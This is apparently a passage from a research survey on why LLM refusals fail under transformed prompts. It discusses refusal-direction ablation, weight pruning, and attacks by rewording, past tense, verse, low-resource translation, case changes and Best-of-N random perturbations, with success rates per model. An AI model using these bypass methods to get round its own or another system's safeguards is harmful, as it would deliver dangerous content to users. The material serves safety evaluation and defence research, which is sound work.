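Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction of this sort largely controls refusal. It was less clear whether the direction represented harm itself or only the decision to refuse. The difference matters for mismatched generalisation, because a model that complies with an encoded request might not have represented the request as harmful, or might have represented the harm without refusing.

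In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared the hidden state at the last token of the user's request with the hidden state at the last of the fixed markers that chat software adds after the request to show that it is the model's turn. Removing these markers lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 96% to 58.9%, and lowered the rates for the other two models by 15 to 17 percentage points.

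Models refuse most harmful prompts and answer most harmless ones, so ordinary examples cannot separate harm from refusal. Zhao and colleagues therefore studied harmful prompts that the models answered and harmless prompts that they refused. At the end of the user's request, these exceptions mostly grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful prompt that the model later answered resembled other harmful prompts. At the end of the closing markers, they grouped by whether the model refused.

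This grouping is a correlation, so it shows that the hidden states contain information about harm, but not that the model uses that information to produce its response. To test whether it does, the researchers used steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden states while the model runs. Adding the harm direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless prompts, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. Because both directions caused refusals, this test alone didn't distinguish them.

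The researchers then added a question to each prompt asking whether it could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless prompt the right answer is "No", which is also a typical start to a refusal. Adding the harm direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the prompt had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things. Steering can show that a change in hidden states is enough to change a response, although it may push the model into states that no real prompt would produce.

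Later work supports the separation between the harm and refusal directions. *HARC* (2026) found that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that a similar structure appears in five model families. It proposes that some successful attacks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harm signal is present.

Zhao and colleagues had already compared several types of attack in this way, though none that used encoding. Optimised strings of characters and elaborate prompt templates generally suppressed the refusal signal, and in some cases the harm signal stayed high. Persuasive rewording, by contrast, sometimes moved the harm signal itself to the harmless side. A rewording that adds a justification may therefore affect a model's assessment of the request as well as changing its form, which raises the question for testers of whether the new prompt is still a faithful version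 of the old one.

A filter that uses the model's own hidden states could narrow the gap between filter and model, because it works on whatever meaning the model has recovered. Zhao and colleagues built one from the harm direction. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of the persuasive prompts that had got past the model, while Llama Guard 3, a separate filter model, caught 17.8%. But on prompt templates it caught only 53.5%, while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%.

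### Whether the representations survive translation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 other languages. They extracted a refusal direction from the English prompts and removed it from the hidden states while the models processed each language. If *x* is a hidden state and *r̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the edited state is

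*x*′ = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

This subtracts the part of *x* that lies along the refusal direction. The edit greatly increased compliance with harmful prompts in every language. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai also worked, raising compliance to nearly 90% or more in the other languages. Adding a direction brought compliance near zero in most languages. These models appear to use much the same refusal mechanism in every language, so their weakness to translated prompts probably comes from the earlier step that triggers it.

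Wang and colleagues suggest that the models separate harmful and harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. The score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the researchers averaged it over all prompts. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. For Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.50 in English but only 0.22 in German, 0.24 in Thai and 0.23 in Chinese.

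The suggestion is plausible, but the scores do not closely match the model's behaviour. Yoruba scored 0.32 on the same model, higher than German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that sit close together without being well separated from harmless ones. Even so, overlap alone cannot explain why the model is so much less safe in one language than another. They also measured the overlap at the layer that produces refusal, which comes after the model has identified harm, so the results do not show whether the model fails to identify harm in translated prompts.

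### Whether they survive encoding

There is less evidence on encoded text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested classifiers that read hidden states and predict whether a prompt is harmful. Interpretability researchers call these classifiers probes, but they are unrelated to garak's probes. The study used five ciphers that replace, rearrange or number the characters of a prompt. It reports results as AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%.

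The classifiers scored about 60% on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1, which could not read the ciphers. The study treats that score as close to chance. The hidden states did reflect the harmful content in versions further trained to decode the ciphers. This fits the idea that a model must be able to decode a message before it can represent the message as harmful. The result is weaker evidence about refusal, because this kind of adversarial training can also remove a model's safeguards. A model that learned Base64 in pretraining and then had normal refusal training might behave differently.

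The results of classifiers like these are also easy to misread. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on plain prompts and applied it to encoded ones. A standard significance test suggested that it could detect the content under 14 of 15 encodings, but only two passed when compared with encodings that the model definitely could not decode. Part of the problem was prompt length, which encoding does not hide. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones about 74, and this difference alone is enough to give an AUROC of 0.654. A score of about 60% on an unreadable cipher could therefore reflect only length.

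Zhang and colleagues later found that they had trained and tested the classifier on the same items, so it could succeed by recognising individual prompts. They withdrew the result, which leaves open whether their models lose the information about harm in encoded text or keep it and fail to use it.

Their tests of behaviour held up better. They replaced 21 Latin letters in each prompt with near-identical Cyrillic ones, which all four of their models could usually still read, and used a template to tell the model that the text was encoded. Llama-3.1-8B normally refused 92% of harmful prompts and 10% of harmless prompts on similar topics. With the altered text, it refused 99% of both. In its simplest form, mismatched generalisation predicts fewer refusals here, not more. But the model's refusals no longer depended on whether a prompt was harmful, which is also a failure to generalise, even though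 the resulting response is cautious rather than dangerous.

The template caused most of the change in Llama. With ordinary text inside it, the model refused 83% of the harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B refused only 12% in the same test, but 33% when the letters were changed as well. An explanation based on unfamiliar characters therefore fits Qwen better than Llama, which seems to have reacted mainly to being told that the text was encoded.

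Zhang and colleagues also checked how refusal training affects altered text. They used Tülu 3, a model whose developers released versions from three successive stages of training, and took the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones:

| | After the first stage | After the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Cyrillic letters and template | 0.20 | 0.46 |

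Both rows rose by about the same amount, whereas the second would have stayed flat if this training had worked only on familiar text. Mismatched generalisation therefore seems to be a matter of degree, at least for this change. The finding may not extend to Base64, which none of the models in the study could read.

### Removing the weights that support harmful answers

Most of these studies start with the prompt and look for signs of harm or refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, started with the answer. They looked for the weights, the learned numbers inside a model, that it needs to write a harmful response, and removed them by setting them to zero. This is called pruning, and it works like this:

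1. Disable the model's refusals and collect its answers to harmful requests.
2. For each weight *W*, calculate the score *W* × ∂*L*/∂*W*. Here *L* is the loss, −log *p*(response | prompt), which is high when the model finds the harmful answer improbable.
3. Calculate similar scores on ordinary instructions to find the weights that matter for general ability.
4. Set to zero the weights that most support harmful answers, except those that are also important for ordinary ones.

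The score in step 2 estimates how setting a weight to zero would affect the loss. For example, if a weight is 0.02 and the loss has a slope of −0.5 with respect to it, the score is −0.01. Setting that weight to zero raises the loss by about 0.01, which makes the harmful answer slightly less probable. The method prunes the weights with the most negative scores.

Orgad and colleagues removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights, or roughly 70,000 to 140,000 in a model with 14 billion. This sharply reduced harmful answers and had little effect on most general abilities. Removing random weights of similar size did not have the same effect.

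They then tested the pruned models with several kinds of attack, including Base64. Llama-3.1-8B could not decode Base64, so they excluded it, and none of the three models could decode ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. For the other two models, they sent 150 harmful prompts and used an automated judge to score each response from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The figures are averages over three runs, and the plain English scores come from a control in the same study's translation test:

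| | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, plain English, before pruning | 0.088 | 0.095 |
| Mean score, Base64, before pruning | 0.139 | 0.112 |
| Mean score, Base64, after pruning | 0.016 | 0.027 |
| Base64 responses above 0.3, before pruning | 20.9% | 17.8% |
| Base64 responses above 0.3, after pruning | 2.0% | 3.1% |

The researchers had chosen the weights using plain English prompts, yet pruning them also removed most of the harmful answers to Base64 prompts and reduced harmful answers to translated prompts in all nine languages they tried. This suggests that the model can rely on some of the same weights to write its answer when a request comes in different forms.

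The experiment is a weaker test of why Base64 gets past refusal, because there was little mismatched generalisation to explain. Before pruning, Base64 raised the mean score only slightly above that for plain English, and for the 32B model the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Orgad and colleagues also describe the attack as having limited effect on these models.

Pruning shows that a behaviour depends on certain weights, but not that those weights produce it by themselves. Orgad and colleagues claim only that the weights are necessary, and they found that a model collapses when only these weights are kept. The pruned models also refused more often in general and lost some ability to follow instructions, so their Base64 scores may have fallen because they could no longer write harmful answers, because they had become more cautious, or because they had become worse at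 decoding.

Other tests in the study suggest that increased caution does not explain the whole effect. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often responded to plain harmful requests with repetitive or incoherent text. The models could still detect harmful requests and explain the danger in them once the researchers supplied the first words of the response to get past a refusal. Pruning the weights behind refusal left the ability to write harmful answers intact. Recognising harm, refusing and writing a harmful answer thus depend at least partly on different weights, so a transformation could disrupt refusal without disrupting the other two.

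## Experiments that reword or translate the request

Researchers have tested whether models still refuse harmful requests after they are reworded or translated. The changes range from close paraphrases, to changes in tense and style, to translation into another language. Larger changes have generally had larger effects, but they also make it harder to be sure that the new prompt has the same meaning as the original.

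### How automatic paraphrase works

A paraphrase model is usually a sequence-to-sequence model, which takes one piece of text and produces another. An encoder turns the original sentence *x* into vectors, and a decoder then writes the paraphrase *y* one token at a time. The probability of the whole paraphrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) × *p*(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*) × …

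Suppose the original is "List three ways to remove red wine from a white shirt", and the model gives "Name" a 50% chance of being the first word and "What" a 40% chance. Software that always took the most probable word would start with "Name". But if "three" follows "Name" 60% of the time and "are" follows "What" 90% of the time, "What are" is a more probable beginning than "Name three", at 36% against 30%. Beam search finds it because it keeps both first words as candidates while it considers the second.

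Beam search tends to stay close to the original, since near-copies are usually the most probable paraphrases. Random sampling strays further, especially at a high temperature such as the 1.5 in garak's Pegasus settings. Neither method checks that the request has survived. A fluent sentence that asks for something else can still have a high probability:

- keeps the request: What are three methods for getting red wine out of a white shirt?
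- weakens it: Can red wine come out of a white shirt?
- loses it: Why does red wine stain white shirts?

The main objection to the experiments below is that a paraphrase that changes the request tests something different. For example, a paraphrase can weaken a request into a question that "yes" fully answers.

Researchers can compare the reworded or translated prompt with the original, or score the model's response against the original request. Scoring the response shows whether the user got the harmful material, but not whether the model should have treated the two prompts the same way.

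### Close paraphrase and ordinary questions

Close rewording seems to have little effect on refusal in at least some recent models. Moshood and colleagues mostly made small changes of this kind, and they confirmed only 19 failures in 3,672 responses from Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

Ordinary questions are easier to score because they have known answers. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) tested two small open models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Mistral-7B answered 84% of the easier questions correctly in their original wording, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 90%. Across the easier and harder sets, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 percentage points. Some of that loss could come from faulty paraphrases, since spoiling one question in 20 could lower accuracy by up to five points. The models may also have seen the original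 questions during training, in which case paraphrasing removes an unfair advantage.

Large tests depend on automatic paraphrase because they have too many questions to rewrite by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used a model to paraphrase 53,966 benchmark questions. The model refused only 31 of them (about 0.06%), typically because of explicit content, but a tester who asks a model with refusal training to reword harmful prompts should expect many more refusals.

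Average accuracy can also hide a lot of inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends reporting a strict score and an "any" score beside the average. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each in five wordings, and both get 40 of the 50 right. Model A answers eight questions correctly in every wording and fails the other two every time. Model B answers every question correctly in four of its five wordings.

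| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all wordings | 80% | 80% |
| Questions right in every wording | 80% | 0% |
| Questions right in at least one wording | 80% | 100% |

Model B's pattern is more worrying for a safety tester, because a user who can keep rewording a request needs only one version to work.

*RoParQ* (2025) measures inconsistency as the standard deviation of a model's accuracy over three paraphrases of each question. A model with the same accuracy on all three scores zero, even if it is always wrong, so the score means little without the accuracy.

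It is still unclear whether newer models vary less on ordinary questions. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate than Mistral-7B, but paraphrasing lowered both models' accuracy by about the same amount, which suggests that higher accuracy alone does not make a model more consistent. A good comparison would need to test several generations of one model family on the same verified paraphrases.

### Changing the tense

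A fairly small rewording had a large effect on models from 2024. For *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. The same rewording would turn a harmless request like "Write a recipe for sourdough bread" into "How did people make sourdough bread?"

The researchers tried each request 20 times, rewording it each time, and counted the request as a success if any attempt produced an unsafe reply. The percentages below are shares of requests, not responses. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B served as separate judges, alongside a simpler rule-based check.

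| Target | Direct request, either judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 50% | 56% |

Repeated attempts explain only part of the rise, since a single rewording succeeded on 57% of the requests to GPT-4o. The choice of judge matters more for some models. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result falls by half when Llama is the judge.

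The past-tense rewording also turned many commands to write or develop something into general questions. The future-tense test is a rough control for this, because it also moved the requests away from direct commands. It was less effective than the past tense on every model, so tense does seem to matter. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that models may treat questions about history as harmless, or that refusal training may include more harmful requests about the future than about the past.

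The judges compared each response with the original request, and the researchers did not check the reworded prompts separately. The Llama judge was told to count only responses with specific harmful details that addressed the original request. This comparison is a reasonable check when the original asks for information, because a bread recipe is much the same in the past or present tense. It works less well when the original asks for a new piece of writing. "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" becomes a question about how people wrote toasts, which a model can answer without writing one. The researchers saw this problem with OpenAI's o1 models, which sometimes explained how to write an article instead of writing it. They also found that the method was less effective for highly specific requests.

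They then tested the explanation by changing the training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, mixed with ordinary conversations. On the other 50 requests:

| Share of refusal examples | Past-tense success, GPT-4 judge | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
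| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A modest amount of training closed the gap on requests the model had not seen in fine-tuning. This supports mismatched generalisation as the explanation. But the model also began refusing many more harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from a general increase in refusals.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, returned to the question with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful prompts about risks in Nigeria, such as fraud and exam cheating, and put each into four time frames in both English and Hausa. Each model answered each version once, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies. The share of unsafe replies to the English versions was:

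| Model | Present | Past | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 38.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.3% | 91.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 60.0% | 85.0% | 43.3% |

The past tense still raised compliance in all three models. The prompts were different from those used in 2024, and the models answered many of them even in the present tense, so the results do not show that these models are worse than those of 2024. Changing the time frame also changed more than the tense. One present-tense prompt asked how to cheat in a supervised exam, while its past-tense version asked how students did so five years ago. The past-tense question is no longer about the user, and a model might respond to that as much as to the tense.

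Two human experts reviewed 270 of the replies, and the judge agreed with their labels on 86.7% of them. Most of its errors were harmful replies it had labeled safe, so these errors are no reason to think the overall rate was too high.

### Changing the style

Rewriting a request as a poem is a much larger change than altering its tense. "What is the capital of France?" might become:

*Where bridges cross the river Seine,*
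*which city holds the nation's reign?*

The answer is still Paris, but the couplet adds a clue and replaces "capital" with a metaphor. It is also longer than the original.

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models from nine providers on 20 harmful poems, which they wrote by hand in English and Italian. Of the responses, 62% were unsafe. The paper gives no results for the same 20 requests in prose, so this figure does not show how much the verse contributed.

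Their larger experiment has a proper baseline. DeepSeek-R1 converted 1,200 harmful prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks, into verse, and every model received each prompt once in prose and once as a poem. Three open models judged the responses by majority. Overall, the attack success rate, counted per response, rose from 8.08% to 43.07%, but the models differed enormously:

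| Model | Prose | Poetry |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15% | 66.73% |
| Grok 4 | 16.04% | 34.40% |
| GPT-5 | 1.10% | 6.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.01% | 5.45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% |

The word "universal" in the paper's title overstates these results, since Claude Haiku 4.5 became slightly safer and several other models barely changed. Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models in some families refused poems more often than larger ones. They suggest that small models may miss a request hidden in a metaphor or refuse unclear prompts.

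The three judges were also among the 25 targets, so they scored some of their own responses. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, had also written the poems. The researchers collected 2,100 human labels on 600 responses and report strong agreement with the judges. However, they defined unsafe responses to include willing engagement with a harmful request as well as actual instructions, so a vague but cooperative reply could count.

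To keep the requests the same, the researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to preserve the original task and not to add or improve any harmful content. They then discarded the poems, under 1%, that no longer fitted the original category of harm. This check is weak because a request can change without leaving its category. For example, a request for a bread recipe could turn into a poem about why people love bread and still belong to the category "baking".

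*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, tested Qwen3-14B on the same kinds of prompts and found a similar rise, from 10.44% in prose to 46.92% in verse. More than the form had changed, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose prompts.

The researchers took 30 pairs of prompts and removed or added one poetic device at a time. Removing the rhyme scheme turned 5 of 30 harmful responses into refusals. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into harmful responses, but in all seven the rhyme had also replaced an explicit word with a milder synonym. When the researchers deliberately moved the explicit vocabulary from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed consistently. No single poetic device changed them consistently, and the researchers conclude that the effects of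 many small irregularities add up.

Vocabulary therefore seems to account for a good part of the poetry effect, which makes the result less specific to poetry. The result still matters, because a model that refuses only explicit wording has a weakness if milder words convey the same request. A tester could separate the effects of vocabulary and poetic form by adding a third version in plain prose, with the same length and mild vocabulary as the poem.

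Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined Qwen3-14B's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it writes. A simple classifier could tell from these weights, almost without error, whether a prompt was poetry or prose. It was much less successful at predicting which responses would be harmful among the poems or among the prose prompts. The model evidently processes poems differently from prose, so a failure to distinguish the two does not explain its compliance.

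*From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) extends the method to 40 folktales. The tales add a fictional setting and break the task into parts, so they introduce competing objectives as well as an unfamiliar style. They are less like paraphrases than the poems are, and comparing them with plain prompts cannot separate the effect of the style from the effect of the story.

### Translating the request

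Translation replaces every word, but a good translation can preserve the request more exactly than a poem does. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages. They sent each version once to the June 2023 release of GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand.

| Language | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
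|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions that succeeded in at least one of the four low-resource languages (the last four in the table). Because this gives each instruction four tries, the 53% for Zulu alone is a fairer comparison with English.

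Yong and colleagues did not measure how many of the unclear replies came from mistranslation. In some, GPT-4 interpreted "script", which meant a computer program, as the script of a play. Mistranslation probably lowered the success rate overall, because a garbled request is less likely to get a useful harmful answer. The low refusal rate for Hmong shows why a tester shouldn't count every reply that isn't a refusal as a success.

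Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, applied a stricter check. They machine-translated 314 harmful prompts into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu, then translated them back into English and compared the result with the original. They used three scores: BLEU, which counts exact matches of words and phrases, METEOR, which also accepts synonyms and related word forms, and BERTScore, which compares vectors that represent meaning. A prompt had to beat the threshold

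*τ* = *μ* + *σ*

on all three, where *μ* is the mean score for that language and *σ* the standard deviation. Only 47 prompts passed.

Translating these prompts had little effect on seven models from 2024 and 2025. Every model had its lowest rate of harmful replies in English, but only DeepSeek-V3 exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Language had a statistically significant effect on whether replies were harmful, harmless or unrelated (*p* < 0.001), but the effect was not significant when harmful replies were compared with all others (*p* = 0.089). With so few prompts, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

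Back-translation is also an imperfect check. An overly literal translation may make little sense to a native speaker yet translate back into perfect English, and a good translation may fail because of an error in translating it back. The strict threshold may also favour short, simple prompts.

For Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, two translators per language corrected machine translations of 100 harmful prompts in seven African languages. Most of the machine translations came from Google. For Yoruba the researchers used a small open model, partly because commercial language models often refused to translate such material. Each target answered once, and GPT-4.1 labelled the responses as harmful, refused or deflected, meaning that the response was neither an answer nor a refusal. The averages below are for the seven African languages without English:

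| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, average | Harmful, worst language | Deflected, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 15.0% | 22% (Amharic) | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1% | 2.9% | 8% (Yoruba) | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 32.1% | 58% (Yoruba) | 16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 7.6% | 14% (Igbo) | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 4.4% | 10% (isiXhosa) | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0% | 19.3% | 30% (Yoruba) | 11.6% |

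GPT-5.2 is much safer than GPT-4o in this table, and the gap between English and the other languages has nearly closed. But Claude Haiku 4.5 has the largest gap in the table, even though it had the lowest attack success rate of the 25 models in the poetry study on the 1,200 converted poems. A model's result on one transformation does not reliably predict its result on another.

The study also separates the effects of language and content. In another version of the same prompts, the researchers added African names, places and institutions before translating. These additions raised GPT-4o's rate of harmful responses in English from 3% to 23%, and the average in the African languages was 28.1%. Translation raised the rate by 12 percentage points for the original prompts but by only about 5 for the adapted ones. Comparing the original English prompts with the adapted African-language prompts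 would therefore mistake an effect that came mostly from content for an effect of language.

A model that understands prompts better can also give harmful responses more often. On a separate set of 343 prompts written for African settings, Grok-3 deflected about 50% of the Amharic prompts and gave harmful responses to 13.1%, while the newer Grok-4.3 deflected 27% and gave harmful responses to 18.4%. Mixing English into the African-language prompts also reduced deflection across the models, but harmful responses rose in some cases and fell in others.

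Other recent results vary just as much between models. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful responses rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate fell by 7 percentage points. Aya 101's rate fell by 35 points, but the study attributes this to the model's poor grasp of Yoruba. *LSR* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of prompts in English but only 35% to 55% in four West African languages. The study used only 14 prompts per language, so a single prompt shifts the refusal rate by about seven points. In the experiment by Said and Sani, GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, but Claude 4.5 Opus was safer.

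Translation can affect separate safety classifiers too. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that in African languages, some classifiers, including the Llama Guard models, tended to miss harmful text, while others tended to flag harmless text.

Models used as judges have the same difficulty. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label a total of 1,500 responses in six of the languages. GPT-4.1 matched the majority label 79.8% of the time for Swahili but only 57.0% for Amharic. Using Claude Opus 5 as the judge raised overall agreement only from 65.1% to 68.2%. With error rates this high, a difference of a few points between two languages may come from the judge rather than the model being tested.

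## Experiments that change letter case and characters

Lowercasing, random capitals and look-alike characters change only the characters that spell a prompt's words. A person can usually still read the request, so there is less doubt that its meaning is unchanged than when a prompt is translated or rewritten as a poem. But a model receives tokens rather than letters, and a small change in spelling can alter many tokens.

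### How letter case changes the tokens

Many models split text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. This method builds its vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the two neighbouring pieces that occur most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, and rare strings stay in pieces. Because the method treats "h" and "H" as unrelated symbols, it learns each capitalization of a word separately.

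Llama 3's tokenizer has one token for "hello" (number 15339) and another for "Hello" (number 9906). The numbers are unrelated, so the model has to learn from its training text that they are the same word. "HELLO" is rarer in ordinary text and more likely to be split into pieces, such as "HEL" and "LO". An erratic form like "hElLo" tends to be split into even shorter pieces.

Researchers have tried to remove this difference by changing the tokenizer. *UniCase* (2020) describes one that keeps every word token in lowercase, uppercase and title case, so that a word splits in the same places in all three. Mixed-case words can still split differently. For example, the tokenizer could keep "Roberta" whole but split "RoBERTa", the name of a language model, into "Ro", "BERT" and "a".

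### What lowercasing does

Direct evidence on whether lowercasing alone changes a model's refusals is scarce. The closest work uses harmless tasks. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, changed the case of exam questions and reading exercises and measured how much attention the models paid to the correct answer in the text. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

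| Change | Shift in attention to the answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everything in lowercase | usually below 0.4 |
| Everything in capitals | +1.16 |
| Answer in capitals, the rest in lowercase | +2.05 |
| Answer in alternating case, the rest in lowercase | +2.75 |

Lowercasing the whole text barely changed the model's attention, while contrast in letter case within the text changed it more. Extra attention did not always help. Alternating case in the answer lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by up to nearly 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Capitalizing the answer raised accuracy, from 29.6% to 44.4% for the same model on a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. However, the capitals marked the right answer, so the model may have used them as a clue.

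None of the changes had much effect on two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their accuracy typically moved by less than half a point.

These results suggest that lowercasing is a mild change for ordinary tasks, which fits the prediction from mismatched generalisation. But a shift in attention doesn't show whether a model would refuse a request, and the study included no harmful requests.

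Lowercasing a prompt always gives the same result, so sending the lowercase version 100 times tests only the randomness in the target model's responses. Random capitalisation can produce a new input on every try. The question "What is the capital of France?" has 24 letters, so there are 2²⁴, or about 17 million, ways to capitalise it. A model that rarely fails on the lowercase version may still fail often on some of the others.

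### Random changes drawn thousands of times

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested what happens when someone keeps drawing random versions of a prompt until one works. They combined three changes, shown here one at a time on a harmless question:

| Change | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Scramble the middle letters of longer words | What is the cpaital of Frnace? |
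| Capitalise letters at random | WHaT Is tHE CaPiTAl oF FrANcE? |
| Replace a few characters with their neighbours in the standard character table | What is the capital og France? |

The researchers applied these transformations to 159 harmful requests and sent up to 10,000 versions of each to eight models, all now old. GPT-4o judged the responses. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful response.

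When asked once in plain text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests and Gemini 1.5 Pro to none. After 10,000 tries, the rates were 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 89% for GPT-4o. The rate was 52% for a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful answers from inside the model. After 100 tries, the rate was already 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o.

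Some of this rise comes from repeated tries rather than from the changes. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unchanged request 500 times. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate after 500 tries was 24% with the random changes and roughly 7% without them, a ratio of 3.5. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ratio was 3.5 for one and 22 for the other. The changes also worked at temperature 0, where a model's responses vary little. The final success rate was 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

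When the researchers resent successful prompts at temperature 1, the prompts worked only 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers found no pattern that separated the versions that worked from those that failed. They concluded that the method succeeds by adding variety to the input, not through any particular change. Because the main experiment always combined the three changes, it does not show how well random capitals would work alone.

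The success rates followed a fairly regular curve. If *N* is the number of tries, then roughly

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. On a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with slope −*b*. Using only the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the text models' rates at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

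The paper's text seems to have swapped the rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o at 500 tries. It reports 68% for Claude and 56% for GPT-4o. Under the formula, Claude's rates of 41% at 100 tries and 78% at 10,000 imply that *b* is about 0.28, which gives 57% at 500 tries. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 69%.

### The chance of at least one failure

Simple probability explains why many tries find failures that one try misses. Let *p* be the probability that a single try draws a harmful response. The probability that it does not is 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, the probability that *k* of them in a row all draw harmless responses is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The probability of at least one failure is therefore

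1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a *p* = 0.01 chance of failing on each independent try, its chance of failing at least once in *k* = 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000. After 1,000 tries, 63% of requests would have at least one false success even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every flagged response by hand, and automatically excluded replies that were 50 words or fewer or mostly restated the request. False alarms still affected the results, because the search stopped at the first apparent success for each request. If reviewers later rejected that success, the request counted as unbroken even though it had not used all its tries.

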